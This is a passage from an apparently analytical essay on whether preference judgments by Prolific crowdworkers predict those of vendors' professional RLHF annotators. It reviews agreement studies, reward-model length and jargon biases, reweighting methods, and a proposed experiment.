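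The figure of 18.6% is also uncertain. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels this small give unstable verdicts on borderline requests. If 55% of annotators consider a request harmful, most of a random panel of five will agree only 59% of the time. In an appendix, the researchers report that 17 requests changed verdict when they kept only the consistent half of annotators, and 11 when they kept only the inconsistent half. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests. If the simulation covered 150, 18.6% would match the two counts added together, and removing inconsistent annotators would have changed only about 11% of verdicts.

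Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models. But their result shows that quality control can change the majority verdict as well as reduce disagreement with it. A vendor that removes annotators for inconsistency may therefore end up with stricter judges than a Prolific study that keeps everyone, even if both began with the same mix of people. A more direct test of consistency would repeat identical comparisons and remove only people who often reversed their choices. This would catch people who choose at random without penalising those with unusual but stable opinions.

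### Chatbots can pass the checks

All these checks rely on the annotator making the choice. A worker who lets a chatbot choose spends little effort but may look careful. A modern chatbot should pass most gold questions, especially ones that another model selected for their certainty. It will often make the same choice when a pair is repeated, and will usually agree with the expert on clear pairs. Monitoring that catches workers who answer at random could therefore reward those who use a chatbot, and a bonus for passing gives them another reason to use one.

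In the best available figure for research participants, Guntuku found in 2026 that 1% of submissions were AI-assisted. That is too low to explain much of the difference between pools. In Jha's data, for example, language models agreed with crowdworkers up to 7 percentage points more often than with experts. If a chatbot that always agreed with the models had made 1% of the crowd's choices, agreement would have risen by less than one point. The rate of chatbot use among those crowdworkers would need to be several times higher than 1% to account for the difference. A simpler explanation is that crowdworkers and models tend to choose the same styles.

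It is less clear how often vendors' annotators use chatbots. The two best-documented workforces, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, did the work described earlier before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Today's annotators have more reason than Prolific workers to use a chatbot, because they spend longer hours on similar comparisons and may need to agree with a reviewer to keep the work. But they also have more reason to avoid it, because they could lose a continuing income, and pasting a client's unreleased responses into another company's chatbot could break the non-disclosure agreements that such jobs often require. A low rate on a research platform is therefore weak evidence of a low rate at a vendor, where the rate could be higher or lower.

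## What do comparisons between worker pools show?

The most direct test would give the same response pairs to a Prolific sample and a vendor's preference-data workforce, then compare their choices. Nobody seems to have published one. Six searches of computer-science preprints in October 2026 found no example, although they would have missed a result published only on a company's website. A vendor or developer may also have run the test privately. The available evidence comes from studies with other groups of people, different response pairs or another kind of task.

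### Trained annotators and the public on the same pairs

The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Two groups judged which of two responses was better, or called a tie, for each of 209 prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of specialised training, and the other was people hired from the general public. There is no sign that any of them came from Prolific.

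The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs of responses. Most of their disagreements were about whether one response was better than the other. On 25.5% of pairs, one group named a winner and the other called a tie, and on 4.5% they named opposite winners. The published rates imply that when both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time.

Whether 70% is low depends on how often people agree anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. (The simulations of repeated questions described earlier assumed 99% for a careful annotator.) In an early project on summarisation, researchers and their own labellers agreed 77% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). These tasks differ too much for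 exact comparison, but the results show that two groups can agree on 70% of pairs without having different tastes. The agreement rate within each group would help settle this, but the appendix doesn't give it.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, most of which the groups had disagreed on. It agreed with the trained annotators on 64% of the pairs and with the public on 44%. But in MultiPref, Jha found that models agreed slightly more often with crowdworkers than with specialists. Agreement with a model therefore doesn't reliably indicate which kind of annotator made a judgment.

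A cheaper version of the ideal test would have Prolific workers judge pairs that a vendor's annotators labelled years ago, but any disagreement might then come from changes in the task or setting rather than from the workers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), participants in an eye-tracking study chose between responses that volunteers had ranked for an earlier dataset. The researchers used the responses ranked furthest apart, which should have made the choices easy, yet the new choices matched the old labels only 44% to 76% of the time across the listed results. The participants, task and setting all differed from those of the earlier dataset, and any of these differences could have lowered the match.

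### Prolific and Scale AI on different pairs

*Diverging Preferences* examines how often annotators disagreed in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its appendix confirms that MultiPref's annotators came from Prolific and HelpSteer2's came from a vendor. The specialists and crowdworkers whom Jha compared were therefore both Prolific workers. MultiPref's researchers recruited 189 people, who judged about 225 pairs each. (Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 people.) About 1,000 workers in the United States, recruited through Scale AI, made about 75 annotations each for HelpSteer2.

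| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of workers | Prolific | Scale AI |
| Response pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Judgment | Direct comparison | Separate score for each response |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

The kappa here weights large disagreements more heavily, so a difference of four steps on the scale counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. Preferences "diverge" when annotators favour different responses, unless every annotator either called a tie or had only a slight preference.

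Scale AI's workers agreed more on both measures, but differences between the datasets' prompts could explain much of this. In a sample of MultiPref's disagreements, about 20% were over two different ways of refusing a request. At that rate, such disagreements would make up about eight in every 100 pairs in the dataset, or half of the 15-point gap in diverging preferences. The sample from HelpSteer2 contained none, probably because its prompts gave models less reason to refuse.

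The task format also affects how much disagreement a study finds. HelpSteer2 had annotators score each response from 1 to 5, then calculated preferences by subtracting one score from the other. Someone who slightly prefers one response may give both a 4, which hides the preference and any disagreement about it. Having more annotators makes disagreement more likely. If each person independently has an 80% chance of choosing response A, four people will disagree on 59% of pairs and three people on 48%.

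Filtering can make a vendor's annotators look more unanimous than they were. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five annotations per sample but kept only the three that agreed most for its public release. If five annotators split three to two, this rule can make them look unanimous. *HelpSteer2* then dropped about 10% of samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were still too far apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also keeps only the three most similar annotations. *Diverging Preferences* put the discarded annotations back, so its 24% figure avoids this problem, but a figure calculated from the public release would not.

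The vendor, Scale AI, may have done its own filtering before delivering the data. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the first dataset in the series, reports that Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. If it did the same for HelpSteer2, the researchers may never have seen some of the original judgments.

The comparison therefore can't show that Scale AI's workers are themselves more consistent than Prolific workers. It also can't show whether the two pools prefer the same responses, because each kappa measures agreement within one pool.

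### What the annotators disagreed about

The researchers also read samples of the disagreements and classified their likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Layout was a cause in 20% and 32% respectively, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors, such as invented facts, in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that more than three-quarters of disagreements involved taste or an unclear prompt. For example, one MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one.

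The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another moderately (kappa of about 0.6). Still, people in both pools disagreed over length and layout. A Prolific study could therefore be a good guide to what professional annotators disagree about, though not to how often they disagree or which view is more common.

The majority matters because reward model scores tend not to reflect how divided annotators were. When the researchers trained reward models on these datasets, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large in divided pairs as in pairs where annotators agreed. If 55% of one pool prefers the long necklace answer and 55% of the other prefers the short one, reward models trained on each pool's majority labels could score opposite answers higher, by similar margins.

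Differences between worker pools may come from their instructions rather than their tastes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a language model's classification of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, such as politeness, and 1.4% mentioned features that flatter or mirror the user. The researchers counted length separately. They attribute the low rates to their guidance, which told annotators to focus on substance. That guidance may have changed the annotators' choices, or only the reasons they thought they should give. Prolific workers without it might mention style much more often even if their tastes were the same.

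### Prolific workers against reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model choices between pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add technical terms, then rewrite the result in plain language. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of rewriting would appear in both.

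For each feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 Prolific workers in the United States and Britain to judge 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair. All the workers had approval rates of at least 99% and had passed Prolific's test for AI taskers, so they were a specialist pool rather than the default sample. They had to explain each choice in writing. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required knowledge of language research.

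Human majorities chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs and the one with more jargon in 20.9%. Four reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time. But people and reward models had almost the same preferences on list formatting. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

That last figure probably exaggerates the models' mistakes, because the human verdicts are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a pair 100% agreement if all three people chose the same answer and 67% if two did. Three people choosing between the answers at random would average 75% on this measure, or about 71% if they also picked ties at random. The Prolific workers averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on agreement with the user. Many of the majority verdicts could easily have been different with other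 participants, and a model can't reliably match verdicts that depend partly on chance. The overall preference rates are more reliable. With about 90 usable pairs, the human rate for longer answers is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, much less than the 26-point gap.

One explanation for the gap is that different people supplied the training data. The reward models learned from Skywork, a collection that includes HelpSteer2, and Scale AI's workers may have liked jargon more than Prolific workers did. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen response 54.4% of the time, far above the 20.9% on Prolific. But the training pairs also differed in accuracy, detail and much else, and the researchers didn't separate the choices of professional annotators from the rest of the collection.

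The gap could also arise from how reward models learn. If accurate answers in the training data tend to contain more jargon, annotators who pick the accurate answer will usually pick the one with more jargon, and the reward model may learn to give higher scores for jargon itself. Given two equally accurate answers, the same annotators might choose the plainer one, while the model would still score the one with more jargon higher.

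Bharadwaj and colleagues favour this second explanation. When they trained the models on extra examples in which the jargon-filled answer loses, the models' preference for jargon fell by about 26 percentage points. But this training would probably reduce the preference whether it came from the annotators or from a mistaken inference. Telling the two explanations apart would require showing the altered pairs to the people who labelled the training data, or to similar annotators working under the same guidelines.

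### A Prolific sample chosen to imitate annotators

Some researchers who use Prolific try to choose participants who resemble a developer's annotators. Juzek and Ward (2025) did this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* to study why language models overuse certain words in scientific writing.

One study first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which includes learning from human preferences. Both versions continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The assistant version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and used all but one of them significantly more often than the original human-written abstracts did.

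Juzek and Ward then had the later version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords. They scored each abstract by adding the percentage increase for every word in it and dividing by 1,000. They removed abstracts containing the best-known "AI words", such as "realm", then paired abstracts of similar length and picked the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

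Developers often hire annotators in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 Prolific workers from countries there where English is widely used. Ninety per cent were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and their average age was 30. The researchers don't break the sample down by country, but of the 29 places on their list, South Africa is the only one where Prolific's help page now says members can live. If the rules were similar at the time, most participants probably lived in South Africa or had emigrated to another supported country, and neither group would closely resemble annotators in Manila or Dhaka.

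Each participant chose the abstract they preferred in 20 of the pairs, with five check questions mixed in. Juzek and Ward then excluded 46.8% of participants: 11 who completed too little, 158 who didn't answer both attention checks correctly and 18 who repeatedly answered too fast. The time threshold was lenient. Their formula gives a minimum reading time of about 35 seconds for two abstracts totalling 1,400 characters, and they rejected only answers that took less than 40% of that, or about 14 seconds.

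The remaining 213 people made 4,039 choices and picked the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time. In the main test, this was clearly different from 50% (p < 0.01), but that test assumes all the choices were independent, even though each person made about 19. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero, not from 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%. Because this interval includes 50%, there may be no overall preference.

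The preference also reversed for pairs whose high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced". Participants chose that abstract 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for other pairs. Given these averages, about eight of the 30 pairs must have contained the word. One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract, so participants disliked the word that counts in the scoring as the strongest sign of human influence. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" has to other readers. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test.

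If the 52.4% preference is real, it is a plausible starting point for overuse. It corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only 0.1 points, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage that recurs across many answers. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to Llama, which would require Meta's annotators to share the preference and the training to amplify it. Juzek and Ward didn't observe those annotators or train a model on their participants' choices, and they acknowledge that they couldn't fully reproduce annotators' working conditions.

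It is also unclear whether the preference came from who the participants were or from the task they did. Perhaps younger people like these words, many of which were becoming more common before language models existed. Perhaps the words are more common in some African varieties of English, although earlier work by the same researchers didn't confirm this. Or perhaps anyone who skims an unfamiliar abstract takes certain words as a sign of quality. All the participants came from the same broad population and did the same task, so the result fits all three explanations. The last is especially hard to assess because the exclusions removed the participants most likely to have skimmed.

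If two groups of raters differ in several ways at once, comparing them doesn't show which difference explains a gap in their ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared how people from varied backgrounds and raters who knew the safety policy rated the safety of AI-generated images. The researchers hadn't recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of knowing the policy from that of cultural experience.

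### Vendors and Mechanical Turk on the same images

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared four annotation companies with Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups outlined surgical instruments in the same 4,050 frames of video from keyhole operations. The companies supplied 216 annotators and 34 reviewers, and didn't know they were part of an experiment. The 708 Mechanical Turk workers had each completed more than 5,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of at least 98%.

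About 20% of the Mechanical Turk images were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for payment, while the companies produced none. Among the remaining images, the share without a severe error, such as a missed instrument, was more than twice as high for every company as for Mechanical Turk. The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what Mechanical Turk cost.

The companies' internal checks contributed little to this advantage. Rädsch and colleagues measured how well each image's outline overlapped with a reference outline before and after a reviewer corrected the annotator's work. With detailed instructions, review left the typical overlap score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the others. It helped mainly with difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments. Better instructions helped much more than review. Annotators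 who received 16 slides with pictures did far better than those who received seven slides of text, even after reviewers had corrected the text group's work.

This comparison measures the effect of corrections, but not the effect of expecting a review. The companies' annotators knew that someone would check their work, which may be one reason they submitted no spam. Preferences are also harder to review than annotations of instruments, because an annotator whose taste differs from the reviewer's hasn't made an error. Still, the result supports the earlier evidence that instructions matter, and it gives a reason to doubt that reviewing finished work is the main difference between vendors and crowd platforms.

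Mechanical Turk is also an imperfect substitute for Prolific. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), workers from both platforms marked the parts of a passage that answered a question. Among the crowds, Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification did best, followed by Prolific workers and then ordinary Mechanical Turk workers. Three experts agreed far more than any crowd on the main measure. If the order of the crowds holds for other tasks, an ordinary Prolific sample may fall less far behind a vendor than the image study suggests.

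### How directly each study bears on the question

The table ranks the studies by how much they can reveal about whether Prolific workers and professional annotators would choose the same responses.

| Rank | Study | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained annotators and the public, on the same response pairs | A Prolific sample, and agreement within each group |
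| 2 | *Diverging Preferences* | Agreement among Prolific workers and among Scale AI workers | Shared response pairs and a shared task format |
| 3 | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Prolific AI taskers and reward models, on the same pairs | The people who labelled the training data |
| 4 | Juzek and Ward | Prolific workers' choices and Llama's vocabulary | Any professional annotators |
| 5 | *OASST-ETC Dataset* | Eye-tracking participants and earlier volunteers, on the same pairs | Both Prolific workers and professional annotators |
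| 6 | Rädsch and colleagues | Four vendors and Mechanical Turk, on the same images | Preferences, and a Prolific sample |
| 7 | *Whose View of Safety?* | Policy raters and raters from varied backgrounds, on image safety | Preferences between responses, and the policy raters' backgrounds |
| 8 | *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* | Prolific, Mechanical Turk and experts, on the same passages | Preferences, and a vendor's workforce |

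The order of the first two studies is debatable, since only the second includes both Prolific and a vendor. The first ranks higher because its two groups judged the same pairs, so different prompts can't explain a difference in their verdicts. The second would rank higher if the question were about consistency within each pool.

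## When does a Prolific result carry over to professional annotators?

Without a direct test, applying a Prolific result to a developer's annotators requires assumptions about how the two groups differ. Four differences could lead them to choose differently: who judges the responses, what instructions they have, how much effort they make, and which response pairs they see. Separating them helps because correcting one, such as by matching the workforce's ages and degrees, may not correct the others.

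*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) covers methods for applying a study's results to people outside it. The sources of error it lists are differences in participants' characteristics, setting, treatment, and outcome measurement. Most of the statistical methods it reviews correct only for participants' characteristics and assume that everything else is the same.

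A result can also depend on which response pairs people compare, which is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose a flattering answer over a plain one 60% of the time when both are accurate, but only 20% of the time when the flattering one contains an error. A Prolific study that uses only accurate answers would find 60%. If the flattering answer is wrong in a quarter of a developer's pairs, the same people working in the same way would choose it only 50% of the time.

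### The conditions for transporting a result

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages. Pearl and Bareinboim call this transporting the result. For a preference study, the calculation is

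share of the workforce choosing A = sum over types of (share of that type choosing A on Prolific × that type's share of the workforce)

A type is a combination of measured traits, such as graduates under 35. The formula gives the right answer if people of the same type make the same choices on average in both groups, and if every type in the workforce also appears in the Prolific sample. Degtiar and Rose add that the treatment and measurement must be the same in both groups, which for preference data would mean the same guidelines, interface and incentives. They also require that taking part in the study not change how people respond.

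The researcher only has to measure traits that both differ between the groups and change the effect, as *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) explains. If a vendor employs more women than Prolific does, but men and women make the same choices, the researcher can ignore sex.

Prolific data alone can't show that the researcher has measured everything that matters. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) concludes that researchers have to judge both conditions from their knowledge of the subject. They have little such knowledge about professional annotators, because the published surveys mostly cover age, sex, race and education. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) also shows that some results can't be transported however much data researchers collect. For example,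 data from a million untrained people could not show how six months of a vendor's reviews would change someone's choices.

### Reweighting for education

The preference figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose a Prolific study finds that 52% of graduates and 62% of other people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one. If graduates make up 55% of the sample, the overall figure is

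0.55 × 52% + 0.45 × 62% = 56.5%

The researcher wants to apply this to a workforce in which 84% have degrees, the share among Outlier respondents. The reweighted figure is

0.84 × 52% + 0.16 × 62% = 53.6%

The workforce has 29 percentage points more graduates, and graduates' preference is 10 points lower, so the correction is only 2.9 points (0.29 × 10). A trait changes the estimate substantially only when both differences are large. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because it counts some participants more than others. Here, 1,000 reweighted participants would give about as precise an estimate as 750 people from a sample that already had the right mix.

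Reweighting is better for estimating overall rates than for judging a particular pair. Eckman and colleagues note that large labelling projects often collect only about three judgments per item, which is too few to represent a population. They describe a method that copies labels from the under-represented type of annotator. If an item has six labels from one type and three from another, copying the three makes the numbers equal. But the copies add no information, so if those three annotators are unusual, their labels count twice.

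Reweighting can even make an estimate worse. In a variation on Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the response depends on age, but the researchers have recorded people's language skills instead. People with the same language skills may differ in age between the two cities, so matching on skills can give a misleading estimate.

The difference between graduates and other participants could be misleading in the same way. Suppose education has no effect on taste, but 50% of people under 35 and 70% of older people prefer the flattering answer. If 90% of the graduates in the Prolific sample and 40% of the others are under 35, the study will again find that 52% of graduates and 62% of the others prefer it. Now suppose that half the vendor's annotators are under 35. The true figure for the workforce is then 60%, but reweighting by education moves the estimate further away, from 56.5% to 53.6%. Recording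 participants' ages would reveal the problem.

### People with no counterpart on Prolific

Suppose that 30% of the workforce has no counterpart on Prolific, perhaps because these annotators live in the Philippines, and that the reweighted figure of 53.6% is correct for the other 70%. The figure for the whole workforce then depends on people about whom the study has no evidence:

- If none of them prefers the flattering answer, it is 0.70 × 53.6% = 37.5%.
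- If all of them do, it is 37.5% + 30% = 67.5%.

The study therefore can't establish whether most annotators prefer flattery, and recruiting more Prolific workers won't narrow the range. If 80% of the covered annotators preferred the flattering answer, they would be a majority of the whole workforce even if up to 37% of it were not covered. At 53.6%, the majority is in doubt if just 7% of the workforce is not covered.

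The problem could be much worse for a workforce like OpenAI's in 2022, where 13 of the 18 people who seem to have given a nationality came from countries that Prolific doesn't support. If those 18 were typical of the workforce and the 13 had no counterparts on Prolific, the range would be 15% to 87%.

These extremes are unrealistic because annotators in Manila are unlikely to all choose the same answer. Assuming that between 40% and 70% of the missing annotators preferred the flattering answer would narrow the range to 49.5% to 58.5%. But the narrowing comes entirely from that assumption, which needs some support, such as a small study in the Philippines.

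Researchers may do better to restrict the target population to the kinds of people their study covers, an option noted in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023). *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) also describes the choice between narrowing the target and making extra assumptions. For a preference study, narrowing the target might mean drawing conclusions only about generalists in the United States.

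*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference* also warns about types of people who are present in a sample but rare. By the earlier estimate, a default Prolific sample of 300 would include about 16 people who had passed the AI evaluation skills test. If most of a vendor's annotators resembled those 16, the reweighted result would depend mainly on the 16 participants' judgments. If each of them gave one judgment, a percentage based on their answers would be uncertain by about 25 points in either direction.

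Some traits occur in only one of the groups. Degtiar and Rose give the example of applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, where researchers can't adjust for the type of hospital because no community clinic took part in the study. Similarly, if nobody in a Prolific sample has worked under a vendor's review, weighting the sample can't show how such work affects annotators.

### Careless answers

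Suppose that 60% of attentive people prefer the flattering answer, but 40% of the answers in a Prolific study are random. The study will find

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 50% = 56%

If a vendor's annotators had the same tastes but answered at random only 10% of the time, their figure would be 59%. The three-point difference between the two groups would come entirely from how often they answered at random.

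A researcher who knows the share of random answers can correct for them. If 40% are random, the corrected figure is (56% − 20%) / 0.60 = 60%. Gold questions give a rough estimate of that share. Someone who answers at random passes half of two-option questions, so if attentive people always pass, a failure rate of 20% suggests that about 40% of answers are random.

Carelessness that follows a rule is more dangerous, because it can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of attentive people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 40% of the judgments come from people who save time by always picking the longer one. The shorter answer then wins only 36% of the time (60% of the 60% of judgments that come from attentive people), and the researcher wrongly concludes that people like long answers. Randomly swapping the left and right positions doesn't help, because the careless people pick the longer answer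 on either side. A researcher could detect them by including pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse.

### Do results from online panels recur in other populations?

Social scientists have long faced a similar problem, because they often use online workers to study the general public. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, analysed 27 survey experiments that researchers had run on nationally representative American samples and then repeated on Mechanical Turk. Most tested how information or wording changed people's attitudes or decisions. Coppock and colleagues divided participants into 16 subgroups by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party, and compared the effects in each subgroup across the two samples.

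The two samples did not show statistically significant effects in opposite directions in any of 393 comparisons. Effect sizes differed significantly in 59 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of these differences were probably real.

None of the 393 comparisons showed a reversal, but many of the subgroups were small, which weakens this evidence. In 237 comparisons, the original effect wasn't distinguishable from zero, so a significant reversal was impossible. Of the other 156, which are more informative, 118 (76%) also showed a significant effect on Mechanical Turk, always in the same direction.

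Coppock and colleagues think the samples agreed because most people responded to these experiments in much the same way. Effects in different subgroups were close to the average for the whole study, and the subgroups that responded most strongly in one sample were usually not the ones that did so in the other. If everyone responds alike, it matters little who takes part. (The paper says it covers 101,745 survey responses. According to *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a correction notice from 2026, this total counts some survey waves several times and the analyses used 69,599 observations, but the estimates don't change.)

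*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared how students and other groups, including Mechanical Turk workers, behaved. Correlations between behaviours were similar across the groups, but the students' behaviour gave only bounds on how other people behaved. The non-student groups also gave noisier answers. By analogy, a Prolific study might correctly find that people who like long answers also tend to like lists, but misjudge how many people like either.

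Snowberg made a similar distinction in an article published by the American Economic Association. He said the choice of participants does matter when a researcher wants the exact value of someone's discount rate, which measures how much less that person values money received later.

In separate laboratory experiments, Snowberg and Yariv found no evidence that being observed changed people's behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about monitoring at work, though the participants didn't risk losing a job.

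Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings go out of date when the thing under study changes quickly, as it does on the internet. Language models also change quickly. A preference study from 2023 used answers from models that have since been replaced by better ones, and some readers have learned to recognise those models' habits. Even if its results carried over perfectly to professional annotators in 2023, they might not apply to annotators comparing today's answers.

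Task design can also affect the labels people give. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five versions of a tweet-labelling task. Depending on the version, 52% to 59% of labels marked a tweet as offensive, and 27% to 34% marked hate speech. A seven-point gap between a Prolific study and a vendor's dataset could therefore come entirely from task design.

### Direction, size and trained workers

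Evidence from online panels supports conclusions about the direction of a preference more strongly than conclusions about its size. The size carries over only if all four differences are small or cancel out. The direction carries over as long as the differences together don't outweigh the majority's lead, so a result of 75% on Prolific is much safer to generalize from than one of 53%.

Comparisons between randomised conditions may also carry over better than raw percentages. Suppose adding a compliment to an answer raises the share of Prolific workers who choose it from 40% to 52%, and the share of a vendor's annotators who choose it from 50% to 61%. The two groups' percentages differ by about 10 points, but the compliment has almost the same effect in both (12 and 11 points).

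The evidence may not extend to trained workers, for several reasons. Coppock and colleagues compared different people doing the same experiment. They say they did not examine whether the processes in an experiment are the ones that matter outside it. All the experiments took place online with residents of the United States. The researchers also excluded conjoint experiments, which are probably the survey experiments most similar to preference comparisons because people typically choose between options that differ in several features.

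The subgroups that Coppock and colleagues compared also differed in demographic traits, not in training. Training may reverse a preference, as the creative-writing study suggests, and a guideline may do the same, as in the carpet example.

Social-science evidence therefore best supports claims about American generalists who use their own judgment, as some of Anthropic's early annotators did. It is much weaker evidence about domain experts, annotators in other countries, or anyone following detailed guidelines.

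### Designing the missing study

A better test would vary the worker pool, the instructions and the payment while keeping the response pairs and interface the same. Researchers could recruit one group from Prolific's default sample in the United States and another from a vendor's American generalists. Within each group, they would randomly choose who sees only the question "Which response is better?" and who also follows the vendor's guideline. They would also randomly choose who gets a flat fee and who can earn a second round of paid work by passing hidden gold questions. This makes eight combinations.

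Some pairs should differ mainly in one feature, such as length or flattery, some should contain a planted error, and some should be ordinary pairs drawn from the kinds of prompts developers use. Eckman and colleagues warn that a judgment can shift towards or away from the previous item and that quality can fall as people tire, so they recommend randomising the order. They also suggest recording how long people spend on each item. Repeating a few pairs would show how often people contradict themselves.

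Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 60% in one pool and 55% in the other. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, each pool needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 judgments

This total assumes independent judgments, but someone who likes long answers in one pair will probably like them in the next. If each person makes m judgments and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the researchers must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each pool needs about 4,440 judgments from 222 people.

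Asking each person for more judgments doesn't help much. With 100 judgments each, the study would still need about 167 people per pool. The number of people is a better guide to how precisely a preference study measures a pool's tastes than the number of judgments, though researchers often describe studies by the number of judgments.

The 222 people in each pool would be divided among the four combinations of instructions and payment. That is enough to compare the pools overall, but not to test whether the guideline has a different effect in each. Detecting a five-point difference in its effect would take about four times as many people, or roughly 890 per pool.

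The researchers should report all the combinations, because there may be no single correct way to divide the gap. In these invented results, the figures are the percentages choosing the longer answer:

| Pool | Question only | Vendor guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 70% | 60% |
| Vendor annotators | 66% | 58% |

An ordinary academic study would find the 70%, while the developer's own data would reflect the 58%. Giving Prolific workers the guideline lowers their figure by 10 points, which reduces the gap between the pools from 12 points to two. Taking the guideline away from the vendor's annotators raises their figure by only eight points, which leaves a gap of four. The instructions therefore account for 10 points or eight, depending on which pool's instructions change, because the guideline has a larger effect on Prolific workers.

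Even this design can't fully explain any gap that remains. Researchers can't randomly assign people to become professional annotators, so the gap would combine the effects of the annotators' backgrounds, the vendor's selection process and months of practice. Recording age, education and previous hours of annotation would help separate these effects. A one-off bonus round also only weakly reproduces the incentive to keep a job.

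The study need not cost much in wages. At 90 seconds per judgment, 222 people making 20 judgments each would work for 111 hours in total, which would cost about $1,300 at $12 an hour, before platform fees. Vendor annotators would cost more, but vendors' usual contract terms probably make access a bigger obstacle than money. Annotators may also behave differently if they know they are in an academic study. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the experiment secret from the vendor, as Rädsch and colleagues did, but they would need a contract that allows publication and, at most universities, ethical approval.

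### Cheaper remedies

Researchers who can't run such a study can still reduce the gap or measure part of it.

| Remedy | Difference it addresses | What remains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Background, experience and effort | Guidelines and continuing work | Removing people with different tastes |
| Training | Skill, consistency and familiarity with the task | Background and continuing work | Teaching the researcher's own taste |
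| Vendor guidelines | Instructions | Background, practice and incentives | Using rules that are incomplete or out of date |
| Small vendor subsample | Measures the combined effect of people, practice and working conditions | Differences between vendors and between sets of items | Missing small differences |

Screening is the easiest to do. A researcher can recruit Prolific's AI taskers, ask about previous annotation work, or remove people who fail gold questions. But strict screening can change whose preferences the study measures. Juzek and Ward excluded almost half of their participants, and if hurried readers like different words from patient ones, excluding people changed the result as well as reducing noise. Researchers should report results with and without the people they remove.

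Training can bring participants closer to the way professionals work. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a set of gold questions before they start and have a way to report unclear instructions early. This works well when the answers are factual. If the gold questions depend on taste, training and testing will produce participants who agree with the researcher, which is useful only if the vendor's reviewers would have taught the same preferences.

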